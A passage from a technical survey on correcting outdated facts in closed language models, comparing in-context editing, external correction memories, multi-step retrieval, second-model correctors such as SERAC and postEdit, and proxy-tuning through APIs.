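$$r = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{direct}} = o^*] - \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{para}} \neq o^*] - \lambda_2 \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{near}} \neq o_{\text{near}}]$$

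where $o_{\text{near}}$ is the answer that the neighbour question should keep, and both weights $\lambda$ are 1. Suppose a prompt makes the model name Rutte as head of NATO in both wordings, but also as head of the United Nations. Its reward is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. A prompt that changes nothing gets 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, and one that gets everything right gets 1. A spoiled neighbour therefore costs less than a correction that fails completely.

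For each edit, the retriever samples eight prompts. Training compares each prompt's reward $r_g$ with the average $\mu$ of the eight, in units of their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Choices that led to a positive $A_g$ become more likely, and choices that led to a negative one less likely.

The two papers overlap on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, where both used CounterFact.

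| Method | Who ran it | Edit success (%) | Generality (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | Wang and colleagues, one run | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| DR-IKE | Nafee and colleagues | 86 | 71 | 61 |
| DR-IKE | Wang and colleagues, average of five runs | 87.1 | 79.1 | 41.0 |
| MO-IKE | Wang and colleagues, average of five runs | 91.1 | 77.7 | 63.4 |

MO-IKE improves specificity over DR-IKE by 22 points if the rerun's DR-IKE figure is right, but by about two if the original figure is. Several people worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap between the two DR-IKE figures. Chance could have affected the original result, which came from only 100 edits, but a 20-point difference is large even for a test of that size.

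The penalties seem to help. In a single-run comparison by Wang and colleagues, MO-IKE's specificity was 57.7 per cent when trained with them and 50.0 per cent without. But making the penalty for spoiled neighbours a hundred times larger left specificity at 57.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that specificity remains around 60 per cent, and attribute this to the inherent limits of in-context learning.

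That conclusion is probably too strong. Youssef and colleagues measured 84 per cent with ordinary IKE on Llama 3 8B, and Zheng and colleagues got a similar figure on the chat version of Llama 2. Wang and colleagues don't report how the uncorrected Llama 3.2 scores on the same neighbour questions, so the correction may not have caused the whole shortfall.

All of MO-IKE's tests used frozen open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and so did all but one of DR-IKE's. On one fairly recent model among them, Qwen3-4B, ordinary IKE already reached 98.7 per cent edit success and 94.7 per cent generality. Specificity was only 46.3 per cent, and MO-IKE raised it to 53.0. As models become better at using their prompts, they adopt the new fact easily, but the edit still changes their answers about neighbouring facts.

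One could train such a retriever directly on a closed model, since the rewards depend only on the model's answers, but this would take many requests. MO-IKE's settings (300 edits, three passes, eight prompts per edit and three questions per prompt) would require 21,600. It may be cheaper to train the retriever on an open model and then use it with the closed one. Wang and colleagues trained a retriever on Llama 3.2 and used it with Mistral 7B, where it did as well as one trained on Mistral itself. They did not test this with a closed model.

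### Results on closed models

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested the bare statement and IKE on ChatGPT, using their textual editing measure. Nafee and colleagues tested IKE and DR-IKE on Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's API. The two studies used different measures, so the scores are comparable only within each model.

| Model | Correction | Edit success (%) | Generality (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
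| ChatGPT | Bare statement | 85.2 | 86.7 | 63.8 |
| ChatGPT | IKE | 94.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | IKE | 69 | 52 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | DR-IKE | 91 | 83 | 46 |

The pattern is the same on closed models as on open ones. IKE's demonstrations protected ChatGPT's other answers from the edit, and on Gemini, DR-IKE raised edit success by 22 points but lowered specificity by 11.

The bare statement also disrupted answers to unrelated questions. On zsRE, whose out-of-scope questions are random, ChatGPT's specificity was 58.4 per cent with the bare statement and 78.0 with IKE. An answer that contains neither the right name nor the new one scores half a point, so ChatGPT may often have given no answer, perhaps because the stated fact didn't cover the question, rather than the edited answer.

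Both corrections also changed the wording of answers. For the same zsRE questions, the word overlap between ChatGPT's answers with and without the correction was 35 per cent for the bare statement and 28 per cent for IKE. IKE's demonstrations are terse, and models tend to imitate the style of examples along with their content. A company that wants its chatbot to keep its usual tone would have to write the demonstrations in that tone, which makes them longer.

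There is good evidence that the closed models of 2026 use a fact stated in the prompt, but the specificity figures come from ChatGPT in 2024 and a Gemini model that was new in early 2025. Newer models may be better at identifying which questions a fact applies to, but they may also copy the fact more readily, as Qwen3-4B's scores suggest. Someone who corrects GPT-4o's answer about NATO therefore has to measure specificity with their own neighbour questions, starting with the bare statement and adding demonstrations only if it fails.

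### What the demonstrations cost

Youssef and colleagues found that IKE's prompts averaged 959 tokens on Qwen2.5-7B, or about 30 per demonstration. At that length, a program that sends a million requests a day would add nearly a billion input tokens a day to correct a single fact. Processing one edit took 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for a prompt of 58 tokens.

The shorter prompt used Youssef and colleagues' method, which replaces the demonstrations with a few special tokens before and after the new fact. They train the vectors that represent these tokens until the model responds much as it would to a full IKE prompt. On Llama 3 8B, specificity was 88.6 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for IKE. Customers of a closed model can't use the method if the API accepts only text, because they can't submit the trained vectors.

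Users can instead supply fewer demonstrations. With four, or about 120 tokens, Zheng and colleagues measured a specificity of 67.5 per cent on GPT-J, three quarters of the way from the bare statement's score to the score with all 32. Generality was 83.5 per cent, lower than the bare statement's 91.0, and exceeded the bare statement's score only with 16 or more demonstrations. Shuffling the demonstrations lowered IKE's specificity by just two points, so there is little to gain from tuning their order by hand.

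Choosing the demonstrations also takes time. MO-IKE took 0.92 seconds per question on Llama 3.2, including 0.81 seconds to build the prompt. If the correction is the same for every user, the program can build the prompt once and reuse it, but the prompt is then no longer adapted to each question.

Writing the demonstrations may be the largest burden. CounterFact's ready-made records are of little use because their new facts are false. The Darrieux prompt, for example, includes the claim that Catherine Deneuve's mother tongue is Dutch. That is harmless in an experiment, but a public chatbot could repeat it to a user who asks about Deneuve. A working system needs true demonstrations, such as the changes of office in the NATO prompt, and someone has to keep those up to date as well.

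## Storing many corrections and handling the facts they imply

A company that runs a chatbot on a closed model may have hundreds of facts to correct. If it put 500 corrections of 30 tokens each into the system prompt, every request would carry 15,000 extra tokens. Most systems avoid this by keeping the corrections in a memory outside the model, usually a database, and having a program pick a few for each question. Five corrections add only 150 tokens, a hundredth as many. The price difference is smaller if the provider discounts text that opens every request, but it is still large.

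### Finding the right corrections

The program usually searches by comparing vectors, as IKE does to choose its demonstrations, and places the closest corrections before the question.

A short selection of corrections also helps accuracy, because unrelated ones can mislead the model. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four invented facts in the prompt: George Orwell died in Bucharest, Bucharest is in North America, Berlin is in Asia, and Stephen King wrote *Harry Potter*. When asked on which continent the writer of *1984* died, the model identified Bucharest as the place of death, but then used the fact about Berlin and answered "Asia".

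However, a search for the closest correction always finds one, even if none applies. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that no stored edit should affect. Llama 3 8B answered 65.2 per cent of them correctly without a memory, but only 34.3 per cent when a program added whatever it retrieved to the prompt. The program can instead ignore corrections below a minimum similarity, or use a trained classifier to decide whether a correction applies, as the editor SERAC does. If the minimum is too high, the program will miss corrections for paraphrased questions, so the researcher should set it using both paraphrases and out-of-scope questions.

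### Facts that follow from a correction

When a country's leader changes, the answer to a question about the leader's spouse changes too. If the memory contains only the new leader's name, the model has to combine that correction with what it learned in training. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, that tests six kinds of related fact. The NATO correction can illustrate most of them.

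| Kind | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule, such as the reverse of a relation | Which alliance does Mark Rutte lead? NATO |
| Compositionality I | A further fact about the new object | Which country does NATO's secretary general come from? The Netherlands |
| Compositionality II | The edited fact, reached through another subject | Who leads the alliance that Finland joined in 2023? Mark Rutte |
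| Subject aliasing | Another name for the subject | Who is secretary general of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization? Mark Rutte |
| Preservation | Other objects of a relation that can have several | After an edit that adds Sweden to NATO's members, is Finland still one? Yes |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that should stay the same | Where is NATO's headquarters? Brussels |

Half of the edits that Cohen and colleagues tested are recent changes from the database Wikidata, and the other half are invented. They compared three weight editors (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) with a simple in-context correction that starts with "Imagine that". They also ran the correction on GPT-3, a closed model, where it averaged 82.8 per cent on recent facts, 90.3 on invented facts about random subjects and 77.7 on invented facts about popular ones. The weight editors averaged between 38 and 66 per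 cent on open models.

Part of that gap comes from the models, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the largest open model had 20 billion. But the prompt also scored 29 points higher than ROME when both were used on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. All these scores cover only edits that worked when the model was asked about them directly, and only test questions for which the model knew the original facts.

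GPT-3's lowest scores were on logical generalisation, at 33.3 per cent for recent facts and 31.0 per cent for popular subjects. In a sample of 100 such questions, it answered "unknown" or something similar to 49, while LLaMA did so for 28. For a public chatbot, a non-answer is probably better than an outdated answer, but users still don't get the updated fact. If an implied fact matters, the simplest remedy is to store it as a separate correction. Nobody can do this for every implied fact, since RippleEdits alone has around 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

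### Splitting the question into steps

An outside memory also makes implied facts harder to handle, because the correction a question needs may concern a person or place that the question never mentions. A search based on the question's wording will then miss it. *MQuAKE* (2023), by Zexuan Zhong, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, introduced a dataset of such questions, each linking two to four facts, and a method called MeLLo for answering them.

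MeLLo prompts the model with worked examples to write one sub-question at a time and answer it from its own knowledge. A program then searches the memory for a correction relevant to the sub-question, and the model judges whether the retrieved correction contradicts its answer. If it does, the model adopts the correction before writing the next sub-question. One worked example, which uses a memory full of false facts, asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen.

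| Sub-question | Model's own answer | Retrieved correction | Answer it continues with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Courtney Love | Jared Kushner |
| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

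Neither Kushner nor Canada appears in the original question, so the search can find the second correction only after the first step has produced Kushner's name. The model also has to reject two retrieved facts that resemble the sub-question but don't answer it.

MeLLo needs only text from the model, so it works through any API, but it becomes less accurate as the memory fills up. When Wang, Su and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B, its accuracy fell by more than 30 per cent once the memory held the edits for 300 questions instead of one. MQuAKE scores are also inflated, because each question is worded in three ways and counts as correct if any of the three answers is right. A model with an independent 50 per cent chance of answering each wording correctly would score 87.5 per cent.

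### How retrieval errors add up

Suppose the search finds each needed correction 95 per cent of the time, and a miss on one says nothing about the others. For a question that needs three corrections, the chance of finding them all is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857,$$

so the system can answer at most about 86 per cent of such questions correctly, apart from lucky guesses. At 90 per cent per correction the limit is 73 per cent. To find all three 95 per cent of the time, the search would have to succeed 98.3 per cent of the time on each.

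Even with a perfect search, some answers would still be wrong, because the model can split the question badly, misjudge whether two facts contradict each other, or lose track of the steps in its reasoning.

A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate step. If it names the wrong Dutch politician as head of NATO, it will still give the right home country. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also right. Hop-wise accuracy is worth measuring for a working system because a correct answer reached through a wrong name can become wrong after the next update.

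### Errors in the dataset

Many of MQuAKE's reference answers are wrong when all the edits are stored in one memory, because the edits for one question can change the answer to another. Wang, Chen and colleagues found this problem in 998 of the 3,000 questions in the subset that most papers use, and released a version with the remaining 2,002.

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports more problems. Some edits contradict each other, such as one that changes the producer of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo and two that change it to Fiat. In 672 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions only ask for Mohler's religion. If testers also ask questions that should keep their old answers, the edits for 100 questions invalidate 2,013 of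 the other 2,900. The original *MQuAKE* experiments left out such questions, so this last problem did not affect their scores.

The MQuAKE team replaced the subset in September 2024, which removed the clashes between edited questions but not the incomplete wordings. Zhong, Lu and colleagues fixed both. They also wrote a program that hides, for each question, any edits from other questions that would change its answer. On the small open model Vicuna 7B, the repairs barely changed MeLLo's score, from 14.4 to 14.6 per cent. Zhong, Lu and colleagues' own method, GWalk, scored 57.4 per cent after the repairs, up from 36.1. GWalk stores corrections as triples and looks them up by subject and relation, which retrieves fewer irrelevant facts than comparing sentences. The faulty labels had made the gap between the two methods look much smaller, so earlier MQuAKE scores are a poor basis for choosing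 between methods.

### Editing the chain of reasoning

Some questions take several steps to answer, such as one asking for the capital of the country that NATO's secretary general comes from. MeLLo corrects each answer before the model goes on to the next step. EditCoT, which Wang, Su and colleagues proposed, lets the model finish its outdated reasoning and then repairs it.

1. The closed model answers "Oslo" and writes out its reasoning: Stoltenberg leads NATO, he is Norwegian, and Norway's capital is Oslo.
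2. A program searches the memory with each step. The model classifies each retrieved correction as contradicting the reasoning, supporting it or being irrelevant.
3. If there is a contradiction, a second model, trained for this task, rewrites the reasoning. The new version runs from Rutte to the Netherlands to Amsterdam. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no more contradictions or reaches a limit.
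4. The closed model reads the revised reasoning and gives the final answer.

Wang, Su and colleagues tried this on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 300 MQuAKE questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the editor. EditCoT scored 45.0 per cent, MeLLo 15.0 and plain retrieval 12.0. The researchers attribute MeLLo's uneven results to its strict format and handwritten examples, which suit some models better than others. They add that safety-trained models often reject outside edits.

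The check for contradictions and the trained editor both seem to improve EditCoT's results. On Llama 3 8B, its score fell from 40.3 to 32.3 per cent without the check, and to 29.7 per cent when an untrained model did the rewriting. The editor needs only a few hundred training examples and no retraining when new corrections arrive, so someone with one suitable graphics card could use it with a closed model.

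RAE scored highest on GPT-4o, at 59.7 per cent. It draws on a large graph of facts from Wikidata as well as the edits. MQuAKE's questions also come from Wikidata, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues warn that this may give RAE an advantage it would not have elsewhere. RAE also took more than 20 seconds per question in tests on an open model.

A successor, CoT2Edit, works without the separate editor. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to reason from retrieved corrections, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. On Llama 3 8B, CoT2Edit took 1.9 seconds and scored 92 per cent on MQuAKE's implied facts, while EditCoT took 4.1 seconds and scored 79 per cent. However, CoT2Edit's training data included 2,000 MQuAKE entries, which probably helped its score.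 Customers of a closed model can't use the method, because it changes the weights of the model that answers.

### Corrections that arrive as prose

News of a change usually comes in an article or press release, which somebody has to turn into a memory entry. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, tested three forms of the same correction: a single clean triple, a passage of prose, and all the triples that ChatGPT extracted from the passage. One of their datasets, WikiUpdate, contains real changes with text from Wikipedia. These are the results for the open model Mistral 7B, with all the corrections in memory.

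| Form of the correction | IKE, direct questions from WikiUpdate (%) | MeLLo, multi-step questions from MQuAKE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One clean triple | 99.3 | 32.5 |
| Prose | 73.2 | 24.3 |
| Extracted triples | 23.3 | 23.2 |

Extracting triples from an article gave worse results than leaving the prose as it was. A short biography of Rishi Sunak yields triples for his date of birth, his nationality and his office. When the question is who heads the British government, the search may return the date of birth. Wu and colleagues deliberately did not filter the triples, and a system that kept only those that contradict the model's answers might do better.

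Training also helps when corrections are written as prose. Fu and colleagues report 85.9 per cent on WikiUpdate for CoT2Edit on Llama 3 8B, compared with 63.7 for IKE. For a closed model, it is probably safest to have a person write one plain sentence per change, use that sentence for the search, and keep the article with it as evidence. This takes continuous work, and Wu and colleagues list maintaining the memory among the main weaknesses of in-context correction.

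### Conflicting and expired entries

Sooner or later, a memory will contain two answers to the same question. The usual rule is that the newest entry wins. If each entry $i$ has a subject $s_i$, a relation $r_i$, an object $o_i$ and a position $\tau_i$ in the order of arrival, the current answer for subject $s$ and relation $r$ is

$$o_j, \quad \text{where } j = \arg\max_{i:\,(s_i,\, r_i) = (s,\, r)} \tau_i.$$

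A program can apply this rule before the model sees anything. When *MemTxn* (2026) did this and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the share of outdated answers was 16 to 38 percentage points lower than with ordinary vector search, depending on the model. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) cites a gain of 10.8 points from using a fixed newest-wins rule instead of letting a language model settle the conflicts.

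The rule works only if the program recognises which entries are about the same thing. If it filed NATO's secretary general and NATO's headquarters under one heading, a new entry about the headquarters would delete the one naming Rutte as secretary general. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found this kind of error with GPT-4o mini, which extracted both of the fact groups needed for only 34 of 100 multi-step questions. Most of the failures happened because it had merged different relations.

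The order of operations also matters for multi-step questions. *Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly meeting that moves from Room A on floor 2 to Room B on floor 5. If someone asks which floor the meeting is on, a program that selects entries before applying the update will fetch the floor of Room A. The paper's system first works out the current value of every relation. It then starts from the names in the question, follows the current facts for up to five steps, and sends the original records to the model in a single request.

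Song, Xing and colleagues tested this on FactConsolidation, which contains long lists of numbered facts in which later entries overwrite earlier ones. Their system answered 78.3 per cent of the multi-step questions, using about 185 input tokens for each. When it selected the entries first and updated them afterwards, it answered 21.5 per cent, although single-step accuracy was 97.3 per cent either way. On the longest lists, of 262,000 tokens, multi-step accuracy was 61 per cent.

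That last score understates performance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, found that about a third of the multi-step questions at that length have reference answers that the current facts cannot produce. One list moves the capital of India from New Delhi to Grosseto, but the answer key still gives New Delhi. A system that follows the rule perfectly would therefore score about 67 per cent.

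It is safer to record when a fact was true separately from when it entered the memory, because someone may add an old article late, and the newest entry could then be out of date.

| Subject | Relation | Object | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | secretary general | Jens Stoltenberg | 1 October 2014 | 1 October 2024 |
| NATO | secretary general | Mark Rutte | 1 October 2024 | |

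The old entry is still useful for questions about 2020, so the program should archive it rather than delete it. *MindMemOS* (2026) does this by linking each new entry to the one it replaces, and ordinary searches return only the active entry. An entry can also become outdated without being replaced. If Rutte leaves office and nobody updates the memory, the program will keep supplying his name, even to a newer model that already knows his successor. Giving each entry a review date and checking it against a reliable source then would limit how long such an error lasts.

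## Correcting answers with a second model

The methods described so far put the correction in the closed model's input and rely on the model to use it properly. A researcher can instead give the correction to a smaller model that runs on their own hardware. The smaller model can answer the affected questions itself, rewrite the closed model's answers, or shift the closed model's next-token probabilities.

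### Answering the affected questions separately

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, which works beside the closed model. It consists of a memory of edits, a classifier $g$ and a small language model $h$. For each stored edit, the classifier estimates the probability that a new question $x$ falls in its scope. If $e^*$ is the edit with the highest probability, the system's answer is

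$$F(x) = \begin{cases} h(e^*, x) & \text{if } g(e^*, x) \geq 0.5 \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The classifier sends "Who runs NATO?" to the small model, along with the edit about Mark Rutte. It sends "What is the capital of Peru?" to GPT-4o with no correction in the prompt, so the edit can change that answer only if the classifier makes a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier and the small model separately on example edits. The classifier learns to recognize questions an edit applies to, and the small model learns to answer them. Neither needs access to the closed model. An edit can also describe an attitude. For example, an edit describing a negative view of bananas made a small chatbot stop praising them.

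The hardest question-answering test included questions about facts implied by an edit and closely related questions that the edit should not affect. The base model was T5-large, an open model, and the memory held ten edits. SERAC answered 91.3 per cent of in-scope questions correctly and changed 2.8 per cent of out-of-scope answers. MEND, which edits the model's weights, answered 47.8 per cent correctly and changed 25.5 per cent. When Mitchell and colleagues kept SERAC's classifier but had T5 answer with the edit in its prompt, accuracy fell to 27.8 per cent.

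Closed models now almost always adopt a stated fact, so the last result would probably be much better today. A strong closed model can write the corrected answer itself, so the classifier may be the more useful half of SERAC.

The classifier also causes most of the errors. On in-scope questions that required some reasoning, it was right 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent for the small model. A slower classifier, which reads the question and the edit together instead of comparing their vectors, raised overall edit success from 92.1 to 98.3 per cent.

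Even a very accurate classifier can introduce errors if few questions concern an edit. On easy questions, Mitchell and colleagues' classifier recognised 98.5 per cent of in-scope questions and 99.6 per cent of out-of-scope ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 questions were in scope, the system would correct about 98 answers but send about 40 unrelated questions to the small model. That model answered only 12.3 per cent of easy out-of-scope questions correctly, so about 35 of the 40 answers would be wrong.

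### Rewriting the answer

SERAC's small model never sees what the closed model would have written, so its answers can differ in tone and detail. postEdit, the method that Song and colleagues proposed, starts from the closed model's answer and changes as little of it as possible:

1. The closed model answers the question without any correction in its prompt.
2. A program on the customer's side retrieves the stored edit most similar to the question.
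3. A second model, the post-editor, reads the edit, the question and the answer. It writes a corrected answer, or just the word "retain" if the edit doesn't apply.
4. The program shows the user the corrected answer, or the original one if the output was "retain".

The post-editor is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. To train it, Song and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 30,000 CounterFact questions, divided equally among direct questions, paraphrases and out-of-scope questions. In the answers to direct questions and paraphrases, GPT-4 rewrote the passages that depended on the old fact. The target output for out-of-scope questions was "retain". The questions all came from edits outside the test set.

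These are the CounterFact results with ChatGPT as the closed model. The first four columns use the textual editing measure, which checks the names in an answer. The last column uses textual retention, which measures how much of the original wording remains.

| Method | Direct | Paraphrase | Out of scope | Average editing | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 94.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 88.47 | 21.97 |
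| SERAC | 95.4 | 87.4 | 96.1 | 92.97 | 56.43 |
| postEdit | 96.8 | 94.7 | 99.4 | 96.97 | 92.65 |

The retention averages include out-of-scope answers, most of which SERAC and postEdit leave unchanged. On direct questions only, retention was 88.7 for postEdit, 35.7 for SERAC and 24.1 for IKE.

postEdit's lead in editing is less certain. Song and colleagues discarded any GPT-4 rewrite that did not score perfectly on their two editing measures, so they trained the post-editor on examples chosen with the same measures they later used to test it. On the semantic measure, which checks what an answer entails, postEdit scored 92.5 on direct questions, slightly below IKE (93.2) and SERAC (94.6). It still had the best average, because it did better on paraphrases and out-of-scope questions. It also stayed ahead without retraining when Song and colleagues switched to zsRE, or replaced ChatGPT with PaLM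 2 or a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

The post-editor can change related details as well as the edited name. One edit moved Howard Glacier from Antarctica to Europe. ChatGPT had added that the glacier was in the northern part of the Antarctic Peninsula, and the post-editor changed this to the northern part of the continent. When another edit changed the origin of the band I Am Kloot from Manchester to Bilbao, the post-editor also replaced England with Spain. For the NATO correction, it would have to change "Jens Stoltenberg, a former prime minister of Norway" to "Mark Rutte, a former prime minister of the Netherlands".

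In 2024, training the editing model made a large difference. When ChatGPT edited answers from instructions alone, the average semantic score fell from 94.7 to 82.5, mainly because it changed answers it should have left alone. A trained editor with 1.8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4. Current models follow instructions much better, so it makes sense to try one with a plain editing prompt before collecting thousands of training examples.

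The training examples also have to cover every kind of question. When the training set had no paraphrases, the semantic score on paraphrased questions was 12.9. When it had no out-of-scope questions, the score on those was 4.7, because the post-editor had never learned to output "retain".

### Keeping corrections from the provider

IKE sends the correction and its demonstrations to the provider with every request. That doesn't matter for the NATO correction, which is public, but a company may also want its chatbot to know about an unannounced merger or a customer's new contract. With postEdit, the company runs the memory, the retriever and the post-editor itself, so the provider never sees the corrections. SERAC has the same advantage if its small model runs locally. The provider still receives the users' questions, which may reveal a lot. If the company uses another provider's hosted model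 as the editor, that provider sees the corrections.

In a conversation, the program normally sends the earlier messages again with each new question. If these messages include the corrected answer, the provider sees the new fact after all. If the program sends the original answer instead, the closed model will keep answering as if Stoltenberg led NATO.

postEdit also avoids refusals by the closed model, because the correction goes to the post-editor instead of into the closed model's prompt. When Song and colleagues used IKE to put edits in the prompt of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it often refused to use them in its answers. *ScEdit* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 also noticeably resisted false facts in its prompt.

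### Correctors that have to find the error

postEdit's memory contains the right answer. Other correctors receive only the question and the closed model's answer, and must first work out what is wrong. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general design. A critic model $\mathcal{C}$ comments on the answer, and a refining model $\mathcal{R}$ rewrites it:

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(x), \qquad c = \mathcal{C}(x, \hat{y}), \qquad y_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{R}(x, \hat{y}, c)$$

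The feedback $c$ can be a score or a written comment. This design suits errors that nobody has listed in advance. However, if the critic's training data is also out of date, it will accept the outdated answer "Stoltenberg". For known changes, giving the critic the stored correction or a reliable source is safer.

A corrector can often work with more than one model. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier method by Welleck and colleagues, in which a trained corrector improves another model's output, repeatedly if necessary. They tested it on writing programs that solve maths problems, writing text that had to contain certain words, and reducing toxic language. A corrector trained with one model did about as well on a larger model as a corrector trained for that larger model. This matters to customers of closed models, who would otherwise have to train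 a new corrector whenever the provider retires a model.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) uses the small model as an advisor: for each question, it writes advice that a program adds to the closed model's prompt. During training, the advisor generates different advice, the closed model answers, and a reward for the answer determines which advice becomes more likely. The method needs only API access to the closed model. An advisor trained with a small, cheap model can also advise a stronger one without further training. Because the advice is in the prompt, the provider can read it, and the closed model may not follow it.

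### Shifting the probabilities

A third approach, proxy-tuning, changes the choice of each token while the large model is writing. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small open model and compare it with its untuned version. They then add the difference to the large model's scores. If $s_M$, $s_{M^+}$ and $s_{M^-}$ are the scores that the large, small tuned and small untuned models give to every possible next token, the new probabilities are

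$$p = \text{softmax}\big(s_M + s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}\big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Log-probabilities work as well as raw scores, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels out.

Suppose the large model gives "Jens" a score of 5 and "Mark" a score of 2. If these are the only options, "Mark" has a probability of about 5 per cent. Training the small model on recent news lowers its score for "Jens" from 3 to 2 and raises its score for "Mark" from 1 to 4. Adding these changes, −1 and +3, to the large model's scores makes them 4 and 5, which raises the probability of "Mark" to 73 per cent.

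Liu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models as the small pair to bring the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 close to its chat version. Proxy-tuning closed 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned and chat versions on average, but the figure varied widely by task. On school mathematics, it raised accuracy from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, while the chat version scored 51.8 per cent. On a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model scored 85.1 per cent, higher than the chat version's 79.6 per cent.

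These tests concern general habits, and proxy-tuning is probably better suited to those than to single facts. It has no classifier to limit its scope, so any side effect of training the small model carries over to every answer. Liu and colleagues found that it influenced reasoning steps and style more than factual statements.

They tested the method on new facts with GPT-3.5, using 3,531 multiple-choice questions about recent news. They trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent. GPT-3.5 improved only from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent. They did not compare this with putting the same articles in GPT-3.5's prompt, which would have been a natural comparison.

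The test had to be multiple-choice because OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. To proxy-tune a longer answer, the program must choose a token, add it to the text and request scores for the next one.

The large and small models must also share a vocabulary of tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) relaxes this requirement by combining the models' predictions byte by byte. It used two OLMo 2 models, each with 1 billion parameters, to steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination outperformed both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

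### What current APIs expose

None of the three main providers documents a way to get scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI comes closest, as its *Create chat completion* lets programs request log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens. But according to *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop these requests unless they switch reasoning off. They can do so with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

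Requests that the documentation permits can still fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported server errors on several GPT-5 models when they asked for more than one candidate token.

Google has withdrawn access to log-probabilities in its newest Gemini models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. In August 2026, a forum user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why they no longer worked, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. Anthropic's API did not return log-probabilities in 2025.

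So proxy-tuning works at best on some OpenAI models, for single-token answers such as a choice between A and B, and the correct token must be among the 20 candidates.

OpenAI's API also has a setting called logit bias, which could avoid the need for log-probabilities. The program sends a number between −100 and 100 for any token, and the server adds it to that token's score before sampling. Proxy-tuning also adds a number to each token's score, $s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}$, which the program can calculate from the two small models alone. Sending these numbers as biases would let the server apply proxy-tuning to the first token of an answer. But the biases stay the same for the whole answer, and proxy-tuning needs new values for each token generated.

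### Delay, long answers and actions

SERAC adds little delay. In Mitchell and colleagues' main question-answering test, out-of-scope questions took 92 milliseconds instead of 87. In-scope questions took only 31 milliseconds because the small model was faster than the base model.

postEdit takes longer, because the post-editor can't start until the closed model has finished. A chatbot that normally shows its answer word by word has to hold it back. If the edit applies, the post-editor then writes the whole answer again. Skipping the post-editor when no stored edit is similar enough would save time, but when Song and colleagues let a similarity threshold decide whether to edit, the semantic score on paraphrases fell from 92.1 to 85.2.

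Proxy-tuning made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 about one and a half times slower when the three models ran one after another. Through an API, it would also need a separate request for every token.

In Song and colleagues' tests, the answers given to postEdit for correction averaged only a few dozen words. A long report is harder to correct because the old fact can shape its content without being stated. For example, if GPT-4o still treats Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general, a briefing it writes on how the secretary general's background affects NATO policy will mostly concern Norwegian politics. Replacing only Stoltenberg's name would make the briefing worse, and rewriting it properly would require the small model to contain as much knowledge as the large one.

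An agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs, can also act on the old fact before it writes a final answer. If it emails an invitation to Stoltenberg, correcting its report afterwards doesn't recall the email. The customer's program often runs these calls, so it can check them first. OpenAI already advises developers to validate the details of each call, because the model may invent some of them. The same check could look for outdated facts, but it can't cover actions that run entirely on the provider's servers.

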